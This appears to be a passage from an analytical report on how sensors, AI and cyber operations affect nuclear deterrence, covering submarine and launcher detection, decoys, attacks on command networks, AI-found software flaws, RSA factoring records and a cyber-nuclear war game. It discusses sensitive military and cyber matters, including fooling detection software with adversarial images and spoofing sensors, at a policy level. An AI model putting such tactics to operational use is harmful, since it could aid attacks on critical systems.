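A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ordinary magnetic sensor can detect a well-protected missile submarine from a few hundred metres away. A superconducting sensor might have a range of a few kilometres, and the theoretical limit is perhaps 10 kilometres. The Earth's field also fluctuates by far more than the signal such a sensor would need to detect.

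Submarines also disturb the sea surface. A shallow, fast submarine can raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine raises no detectable waves.

The size of the ocean makes short-range sensors impractical for a general search. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within missile range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that continuous coverage of that area would take millions of sensors if each could detect a submarine from 5 kilometres away. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater drones. If AI doubled the detection range to 10 kilometres, continuous coverage would still take almost a million sensors.

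Even a daily scan would not be enough for an attack. In 24 hours a submarine moving at 5 knots can travel 220 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 150,000 square kilometres. It can also move into water that the searcher has already checked. A random search with enough effort to cover the whole area once has about a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes three times the effort, and no amount of effort makes detection certain.

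Some writers expect drones to overcome these limits. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, argues that hundreds of cooperating vessels could combine weak signals that mean little separately, and that AI could predict where a submarine will go next. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes swarms that could find missile submarines and then follow them. Following a submarine is harder than finding it, because the drone has to keep up with a nuclear-powered vessel for weeks. Fetter and Sankaran think only another nuclear-powered vehicle could do so. The drone would also have to report its position without revealing itself.

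### Where geography helps the hunter

Drones and short-range sensors are more promising in narrow waters. A line of magnetic sensors might detect a quiet submarine passing through the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines.

Navies have found submarines when conditions were right. Soviet submarines were noisy for much of the Cold War and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. At times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center.

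The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines and kept many of them in *bastions*, seas near its own coast that its ships and aircraft could defend. Russia still does this, and China does something similar. A bastion is much smaller than the open ocean, but an enemy hunting submarines there has to get past mines, aircraft and attack submarines. The United States also has fewer attack submarines for this work, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in total by late 2022. Stefanick argues that new sensors will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and repair equipment more easily near home than off an enemy's coast.

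*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned Chinese network in five layers, from the seabed to space, that would make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide in the western Pacific. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, considers China's expansion of its nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed submarine fleet part of an effort to undermine American undersea superiority. A sensor network near China could protect those submarines from American forces hunting them, but it would be much less useful against an American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific.

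Hunting in a bastion could also cause inadvertent escalation. According to Finabel (2026), passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish a missile submarine from a non-nuclear one, and active sonar tends to be even worse. A navy that meant to sink only attack submarines might therefore sink part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

### Is concealment ending?

Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. *Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that direct them. They note that the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and that the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process the data. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce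 weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives the enemy fewer targets to destroy.

They accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge and that the most powerful countries should be able to keep their weapons safe. But they expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle.

The disagreement with the sceptics is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. Stefanick expects Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to counter persistent surveillance, but they are unsure whether governments will trust their countermeasures enough to avoid building more weapons. These arguments offer little reassurance to North Korea, because it has little territory in which to hide launchers and no large navy to protect submarines.

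AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes a newer argument, suggesting that AI-assisted weapons research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. A longer version, pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that large satellite constellations, space-based missile defences and better guidance all rely on known technology that is now too slow or expensive to deploy at the necessary scale. If AI made deployment much cheaper, a first strike might become feasible.

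This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts for the next 20 years, particularly for launchers, because the cost of tracking them is a large part of their protection. It is less persuasive for submarines, because radar on cheap satellites still could not penetrate seawater, and navies would still have to deploy any breakthrough in sonar across a very large ocean.

In *Military Deception*, published in War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) think AI will help deception more than detection, which is almost the opposite of Lieber and Press's conclusion. They recall an American admiral's prediction, around 2000, that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Two decades later, the prediction had not come true, even though computers had improved.

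There is good reason to expect deception to work, because the finder has to identify the real launcher, while the hider only has to create enough doubt to prevent an attack. The hider also controls what the enemy's sensors record and can test its decoys against its own AI. But a decoy has to resemble a real launcher on cameras, radar and heat sensors, and behave like one for weeks. Software that compares data from all these sources may be good at detecting inconsistencies, such as a supposed launcher that never refuels.

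### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Measure | How it hinders the search | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy launchers | The attacker has to follow and target more vehicles | Decoys need crews and upkeep, and they make real weapons harder to count under a treaty |
| Nets and tunnels | They break the track between one look and the next | The enemy may watch the exits |
| Launchers that look like ordinary trucks | They disappear into normal traffic | Ordinary trucks become possible targets |
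| Radio silence | The enemy has no signals to intercept | Crews are harder to reach, even with an order to stop |
| Jamming or destroying satellites | Launchers can move while the enemy cannot see | It may look like the start of an attack |
| Dispersal | The enemy has to search many places at once | It may look like preparation for a strike |

Some of these measures are cheap and need little technology. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40 can reach an area 2.25 times as large in the same time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common semi-truck, hundreds of thousands of which were on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran also expect that a state could use AI to generate fake radio traffic and set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

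The hider can fool the enemy's detection software without having a copy of it. Researchers have trained a substitute program on the same task, found images that it misclassified, and shown that the same images often fooled other programs too. In 2020, one group of researchers defeated 13 defences against this kind of attack. Fooling software with paint on a muddy truck is harder than doing it with a digital image, so a camouflage net is probably still the better option.

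Submarines can use similar tricks. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Even if the enemy eventually recognizes the decoys, they may give the submarine the few hours it needs to move away.

### Finding one launcher and destroying a whole force

A successful test against one launcher is weak evidence that an attack on a hundred would succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and that each outcome is independent of the others. On average, five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, that chance is only about 37 per cent.

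In practice the chances would not be independent. A single kind of decoy that fools the software may save 30 launchers at once. The attacks would also have to land at nearly the same time, because the first explosion would warn everyone else. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would not, because a single missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

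Some analysts think that a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to prevent an attack, so even a vulnerable arsenal deters well. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes this as the optimistic view.

That view is convincing for a government choosing between peace and a surprise attack, but weaker for a leader who already expects the enemy to strike. Such a leader might accept five surviving launchers if the alternative seemed to be facing all 100. An imperfect ability to find launchers can therefore be useless in peacetime and still lower *F* enough to matter in a crisis.

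### What a state does when it fears being found

States tend to assume the worst about an enemy's software, so a video of it tracking one launcher across a training range might be enough to alarm them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) observes that a small-scale demonstration can change what people consider feasible. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* warns of a related danger, that an attacker that overestimates its advantage may take more risks.

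A government that fears an attack may send its launchers out of their garrisons early. This makes sense as a defence, but leaving takes time, and satellites can watch a garrison gate far more easily than a forest. Suppose the launchers need two hours to get away, the enemy notices after half an hour, and its missiles take half an hour to arrive. The enemy then has an hour to launch missiles that would arrive before the launchers get away. Hersman and colleagues warn that moving weapons to protect them could give the other side a reason to strike before the weapons have left. Satellites could create this danger even if they cannot follow a single launcher through the countryside.

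The government might also put its forces on higher alert, so that they can fire before they are hit, or let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, which may discourage an attack, but it also means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. In Britain's limited version of delegation, submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

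Over several years, the state can build more weapons or better defences, or it can negotiate. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) considers all of these as ways to manage a future in which states can no longer be sure they could retaliate. Negotiation may be difficult if the state with better sensors believes it is winning.

Precautions are least alarming when a state takes them every day. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969, so it does not need to rush one to sea when a crisis begins. A country with mobile launchers could likewise keep some away from base at all times. This would cost more in fuel, crews and security, but a rival would not have to interpret a sudden departure.

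## How can cyber operations against military networks raise nuclear risk?

Cyber operations can raise nuclear risk by making a government doubt that it would receive warning of an attack or be able to retaliate after one. An intruder can cause this doubt even when trying only to spy, or to disrupt conventional forces that share equipment with nuclear ones. No public evidence shows that anyone has disabled a nuclear command network with a cyber attack, and other kinds of cyber operation have rarely led to military escalation. The concern therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how a frightened government would behave, though attacks during the war in Ukraine provide evidence about parts of it.

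### When nuclear and conventional forces share a system

American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also trigger defences against conventional ones, as James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in War on the Rocks in 2018. An enemy whose conventional missiles keep getting shot down therefore has a sound military reason to blind those satellites, but Washington could reasonably wonder whether a nuclear strike was coming next.

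*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes three ways an attack on military networks could lead to nuclear use. One is crisis instability, the pressure to strike first for fear of losing one's nuclear forces. If American strikes on Chinese radars and command posts also cut the links to China's nuclear forces, Beijing might fear losing those forces and use some of them while it still could.

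Acton calls another mechanism *misinterpreted warning*. It can affect even a government that is confident its arsenal would survive. In an example from his article, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, Russia attacks American early-warning sensors because missile defences in Europe are stopping its conventional missiles. The United States also needs those sensors to defend its own territory, so it might conclude that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike. In the model, *p* rises while *F* and *S* stay the same.

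The remaining mechanism is the *damage-limitation window*. American war plans include destroying some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight, which requires working sensors and communications. Leaders who expected to lose these systems might feel they had to act soon or give up the option. Acton later added a preface saying he does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argues that leaders might be reluctant to abandon the plan anyway, partly because they might not realise how badly it would work.

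Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects entanglement to get worse. The United States relies increasingly on shared systems, and cost-cutting after the Cold War left it with fewer backups. For example, it has shut down one of its two radio networks for reaching missile submarines. Conventional weapons can also reach more of these systems than before, and American, Russian and Chinese doctrines all provide for attacks on an enemy's command networks in a conventional war.

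A new weapon can also entangle a system that used to be purely nuclear by giving it a conventional role. Ground radars have trouble detecting hypersonic gliders, so satellites that detect the heat of a launch are probably the best source of warning. If the United States fields conventional gliders, Russia's early-warning satellites will also serve conventional defence, which will give American planners a reason to attack them.

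Sharing systems between nuclear and conventional missions may also deter attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* suggests that leaders may decide a system with a nuclear role is too risky to hit, and points out that states have struck weapons able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. This argument is reasonable for a small war or a cautious enemy, but less reassuring for a large war, where a losing enemy might attack the shared system anyway.

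### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, knocked tens of thousands of modems offline. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack hit one part of the network, used mainly by consumers, and affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, an energy company lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power.

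The Ukrainian military used the network intensively, according to Vumetric's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* (2022). It is less clear how much the attack disrupted the army's communications. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cyber security official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

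Viasat said the attack on its KA-SAT network did not affect the satellite, its ground infrastructure or the company's mobile services for governments, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-accredited cyber centre CCDCOE, lists American, French and Ukrainian agencies among those that investigated. In May 2022 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the attack, but none of them is known to have retaliated militarily.

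The KA-SAT case is evidence that an attack on a military's communications can spill over to other users, including some in countries that are not at war. If one of those users had been a nuclear headquarters, the attackers might not have known. KA-SAT had no known nuclear role, however, so the case provides little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to losing part of its command network.

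### The drone attacks on Russian radars

The drone attacks of May 2024 are a closer test, although they were physical rather than cyber attacks. Ukraine sent drones against two Russian radar stations that detect ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reports that the first attack damaged at least one of two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. The second targeted a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres beyond Ukrainian-held territory, where satellite images showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind.

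Ukrainian officials said that the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces, including drones and missiles, but the curvature of the Earth makes this doubtful. A radar looking towards the horizon cannot see anything 500 kilometres away unless it is about 20 kilometres up. Crimea is roughly that far from Armavir, according to a post by Pavel Podvig in Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’*, so the Armavir radar would miss nearly all drones and aircraft over Crimea. It might briefly see a ballistic missile near the top of its flight. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan, the Middle East and western China, and Acton thought it even less likely to be useful against Ukrainian weapons.

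RFE/RL reported that the Armavir attack came shortly after Russia began exercises with its tactical nuclear forces in the same region. Since 2020, the conditions for using nuclear weapons in Russia's published nuclear policy have included attacks that would undermine its nuclear retaliation. The United States officially told Ukraine that it was concerned about the attacks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent them. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States might have directed them.

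Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, either then or a year later, when Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit long-range bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional missiles. These cases support the Atlantic Council's view that attacks on entangled systems need not cause nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike through the gap in its radar coverage. The same damage from an American missile during a war with NATO would have been far more alarming. Rogozin's suspicion also shows how a nuclear-armed state can blame its main rival for something a third country did.

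### Spying or sabotage?

Nuclear-armed states have good reasons to spy on each other's nuclear forces, especially in a crisis. Even a government that only wants to know whether an attack is coming may try to get into the enemy's networks, because it can watch continuously from there, while its satellites see a given place only at intervals. Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* why the victim may not see the intrusion as harmless.

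The victim of an intrusion may not have time during a crisis to work out what the intruder's software can do. Even if the victim proved that the software could only copy files, the intruder could use the same way in to install something more destructive. The victim would have to worry about that until it found and closed the gap.

A state that discovers an intruder in its command network also learns that at least one of its defences has failed, and may reasonably fear that others have too. By contrast, it usually doesn't know whether the nets hiding its missile launchers are working unless someone attacks the launchers.

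Suppose a leader has a first-strike threshold of 0.60 (*F* is 60 and *S* is 100) and puts the chance of an imminent attack, *p*, at 0.30. Technicians then find an intruder in the network that carries launch orders. The leader now doubts that the country could retaliate, so *S* rises to 120 and the threshold falls to 0.50. If the leader also takes the intrusion as a sign that an attack is being prepared and raises *p* to 0.55, striking first looks better than waiting, even if the intruder was only checking that no attack was coming.

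The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered hackers in its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks today, so during a crisis with one of them, Washington might discover an intrusion by another.

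A government might mistake an ordinary fault for a cyber attack, even without finding an intruder, because a good attack can look like a fault. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown to avoid being blamed themselves.

Altered data may be worse than missing data. Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, also fed false readings to the plant's monitoring equipment to hide the cause from operators. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data the most likely to cause escalation. If warning officers learn that somebody has altered one of their feeds, they may distrust all of them, including the one that shows no incoming missiles.

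### A weapon that stops working when its owner reveals it

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) base their argument in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* on a difference between nuclear missiles and secret access to an enemy's network. States can display their missiles without losing much, as the Soviet Union did when it drove them through Red Square, because an enemy that knows about a missile still has great difficulty stopping it. But a state has to hide its way into an enemy's network, because the enemy will close it once it knows where to look.

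The argument starts from the premise that nuclear deterrence works best when both sides have a similar idea of what a war would do to them. The ability to disable the enemy's nuclear command would change the likely outcome, but a side that has this ability cannot reveal it in convincing detail without losing it, and a vague threat looks just like a bluff. The two sides may therefore enter a crisis with different ideas about who would suffer more, and each may expect the other to back down.

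Suppose that country A has secretly found a way to delay country B's retaliation.

| | What A believes | What B thinks A believes |
|---|---|---|
| A's loss if it strikes first (*F*) | 40 | 80 |
| A's loss if B strikes first (*S*) | 100 | 100 |
| A's first-strike threshold | 0.40 | 0.80 |

B puts its forces on alert to show resolve. It expects this to raise A's estimate of the probability of an imminent attack to about 0.50, which seems safe because B believes A's threshold for striking is 0.80. But A's real threshold is 0.40, so A strikes. B would probably have been more careful if it had known this, but if A had told it, B would have repaired the network and *F* would have returned to 80.

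Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about hidden intrusions than about ones the victim discovers. A victim that discovers an intrusion could panic, but it could also realize that its position is weaker than it thought and decide to compromise.

Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme from the Cold War that an East German intelligence officer reported, illustrates the offensive uses of cyber operations. It supposedly included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Blocking the links would have achieved little by itself, because the Soviet Union would have restored them and expected an attack. Such a plan makes sense mainly as the start of a larger strike, so a state that discovers one in progress might assume that missiles will follow.

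### Acting early and delegating authority

A state that doubts its communications may delegate launch authority, just as it might if it feared for its missile launchers. It might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, because it fears a hacker could use them to block a genuine order. Both steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely.

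Acton thinks that cyber threats could encourage a particularly dangerous kind of delegation of launch authority, because the people able to launch without electronic communications tend to be fairly junior and numerous. If a communications failure isolated ten commanders with delegated authority, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that war had begun, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be almost 10 per cent.

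Some historical evidence suggests that officers can misread a communications failure. Ellsberg interviewed American officers during the Cold War and found that they were inclined to regard a communications blackout as an attack. According to Acton, the United States no longer delegates launch authority in advance, and total blackouts have become much less likely. But a country with a small arsenal and few communication links to it would feel more pressure than the United States to delegate launch authority.

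### Reasons for doubt

Nuclear networks are among the best protected anywhere. Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access to NC3 and covertly controlling it "cannot be overstated". Many nuclear-armed states probably also have several separate ways to send an order. If a state has five and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all five is about 33 per cent. The attacks would also have to take effect at about the same time. Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" is fanciful and that even a perfect cyber attack would be at best a "pause button", because a government with enough time could find other ways to reach its forces.

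A pause could still help an attacker whose missiles were already in flight. Separation is also difficult. Physically isolating a network makes intrusion harder but not impossible. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom also has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and its nuclear and conventional networks may be connected through them. Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their own country is. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote in 2017 that Russia's nuclear command systems were isolated and probably not vulnerable to cyber attack. A year earlier, the Russian scholar Sergey Rogov had called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they could paralyse the whole command system.

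Schneider argues that the shape of a network matters more than whether it is digital. A network of many small sensors can lose several and keep working, and can compare their readings to catch a false one. But the sensors often send their data to a few large processing centres, and an attack on one of these could blind a government much more thoroughly. She thinks inadvertent escalation is most likely when nuclear and conventional forces share such centres. Separate centres reduce that danger, but they also make an attacker more certain about what it is hitting, which could make a deliberate first strike more tempting. Small, numerous, separate systems are the most resilient, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

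Attackers also have good reason to doubt their own tools. They cannot rehearse on the enemy's real network, and a routine update might fix the flaw they plan to exploit without their knowledge. Suppose striking first brings a loss of 20 if the cyber attack works and 90 if it fails, and *S* is 100. A leader who gives the attack a 50 per cent chance of working faces an expected loss of 55 from striking, so the threshold is 0.55. For a leader who puts that chance at 90 per cent, the threshold is only 0.27. If both believe there is a 40 per cent chance of an imminent enemy attack, only the confident leader strikes. Doubts about the tool can therefore discourage a first strike only if the leader giving the order knows about them, and the officers who built the tool may not be the best people to explain its weaknesses.

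Schneider summarises studies of conventional wars, war games, surveys and large sets of cyber incidents, which together suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes calm them. Possible reasons include their limited physical damage, their weaker emotional effect and the room they leave for bargaining. But this evidence comes mainly from ordinary espionage, sabotage and harassment. Schneider and two co-authors noted in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) that there is no large database of intrusions into nuclear command systems. A government that has tolerated many cyberattacks on its companies might not tolerate one on its launch orders in the middle of a war.

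Simple precautions can reduce the danger. For example, nobody ashore knows exactly where an American missile submarine is on patrol, so a hacker cannot steal its location from a headquarters. Acton suggests that states with mobile launchers could likewise stop tracking them after they disperse. This would make the launchers harder for an enemy to find but also harder for their own government to supervise.

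### AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

Attackers usually get into a network through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in its software or settings that lets them do something the owner did not intend. Finding a new one used to take skilled people a long time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first AI discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability to 2024. Through most of 2025, reported AI discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026, one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500.

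Anthropic's Mythos, a more capable model that the company has restricted because of its hacking ability, then found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Mythos also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts that these are spectacular successes but notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how often the model wrongly flags sound code.

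The results bear directly on military networks. In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during tests with American intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them that quickly. In the same Associated Press story, Senator Mark Warner made the stronger claim that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems", citing General Rudd, the head of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA declined to comment. Neither account names a nuclear system.

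Defenders can use the same models, and they have an advantage if they start first. Suppose a network's software has 100 unknown flaws and the defender uses AI to find and repair 80 of them. An attacker whose model also finds 80 per cent would then find about 16 of the remaining 20, instead of 80 of the original 100. If both use similar models that overlook the same flaws, the attacker would find even fewer. The defender of a nuclear network can also search its own code, which an attacker may never have seen, whereas anyone can download Firefox's code.

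Repairing flaws is the harder part for military networks. A company can update a browser within days, but engineers have to test and certify any change to a nuclear link, and the maker of an old component may no longer exist. AI can help write and test the repair, but someone still has to show that it will not block a genuine order. Until then, a government might enter a crisis knowing of a flaw it cannot yet fix. Taking a warning system offline for an urgent repair would leave a gap in coverage, and an enemy that noticed might wonder why the system was offline.

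As AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities, a cautious attacker may decide not to rely on secret access to a network in a first strike, because the defender could find it any day. But an attacker who already expects war may feel pressure to use that access before losing it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well each side thinks the other's search is going, and neither has much reason to disclose its progress.

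The public does not know how much intelligence agencies use these models for attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence work, but adds that any role in offensive operations was unconfirmed. Restricting one model may not keep rivals from gaining the ability to find and exploit flaws for long. More than 100 security experts told the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this but not uniquely so.

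### New results in codebreaking

Encryption keeps messages private and helps a receiver confirm who sent them. One common system, RSA, gives each user a public key containing a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can read messages encrypted with that key or forge the owner's digital signature.

In September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 862 and then 896. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that AI coding agents helped set both records by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who factored the 896-bit number using Claude, said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of these processors.

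The danger falls off steeply with longer keys. For the best known general method of factoring a number *n*, the work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. American civilian standards stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new digital signatures after 2013. The most likely problems for armed forces are therefore old equipment that nobody has updated and any old encrypted messages that an enemy recorded.

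Other AI results also concern old or unfinished systems. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model had found a way to effectively halve the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in legacy 1,024-bit RSA, one of which bypasses older protections on digital signatures.

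Codebreaking would matter in principle to nuclear forces, which rely on cryptographic authentication to ensure that they act only on genuine orders, as Torges (2026) explains in *Single points of failure in military AI command*. But a code based on a secret key that the sender and receiver already share does not depend on the difficulty of factoring, so the RSA factoring record would not help anyone forge one. Factoring is more relevant to surrounding systems, such as the digital signatures that show whether a software update came from its real maker. An intruder who could forge such a signature might get into a network without breaking the launch codes.

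No public evidence connects the AI-discovered flaws or the codebreaking results to a breach of any nuclear network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks as AI enters parts of the nuclear enterprise, but it does not cite such a breach. A successful intruder would want to keep a breach secret, and the victim might too, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring. It may not reassure a rival government at all if that government has read about 27-year-old flaws and still depends on command equipment of about the same age.

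## What do war games, experiments and a recent crisis show?

In the most informative war game on cyber attacks against nuclear command, teams became more aggressive when they held a cyber weapon and more cautious when only the enemy held one. Surveys and simulations with AI models suggest other dangers, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the question. In May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones, satellites and hackers in four days of fighting, but neither used nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that these technologies determined how far the fighting went.

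### Teams with a cyber weapon

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer recruited 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, online and in several countries, at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts. They played in 115 teams of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state for about three hours.

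In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, seizes the region and hints at nuclear war to keep it. In the second, the neighbour invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and no opponent responded to their plans.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some had only an *exploit*, a way into the enemy's nuclear command network that would probably stop the enemy from launching for an unknown length of time. Others had only a *vulnerability*, meaning the enemy had the same kind of access to their network. The rest had both or neither.

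| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the second, 85 per cent of all teams ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

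In Ellsberg's model, an exploit lowers *F* by weakening the enemy's retaliation, and a vulnerability raises *S*. Both should lower the first-strike threshold, but the game's results support only the prediction about *F*. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. Chance could easily explain that difference. But if the exploit had no effect, the probability that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have one is less than 1 in 500.

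The exploit also encouraged conventional attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyber attack on its command network. Nineteen combined the cyber attack with other means, such as air strikes. Gartzke and Lindsay's theory of secret cyber access would predict this pattern, since the access may not last and is most useful alongside other weapons.

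Players trusted their own exploit more than the briefing justified. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same cautious words, but players tended to play up the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second plan. Many players also thought a cyber attack on nuclear command was less escalatory than other options because it was covert, though the victim might well disagree, for the reasons Acton gives.

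Being vulnerable to the same attack restrained teams only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit. In the second, more severe scenario, 92 per cent of the teams with both used it.

Teams with only a vulnerability did not rush to strike before losing control of their weapons. In the first scenario, about 60 per cent of players in those teams said that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. The briefing may partly explain this restraint, because it said that the enemy could cut off the team's ability to launch. That would block a first strike as well as retaliation, and one player explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to". A weakness that mattered only after an enemy attack, such as a fragile relay aircraft, would leave a first strike possible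 and might create more pressure to launch early.

Some vulnerable teams also delegated launch authority to junior commanders or planned to automate it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked the command network, even without a nuclear attack. This order made nuclear war more likely, but the table does not count it as nuclear use.

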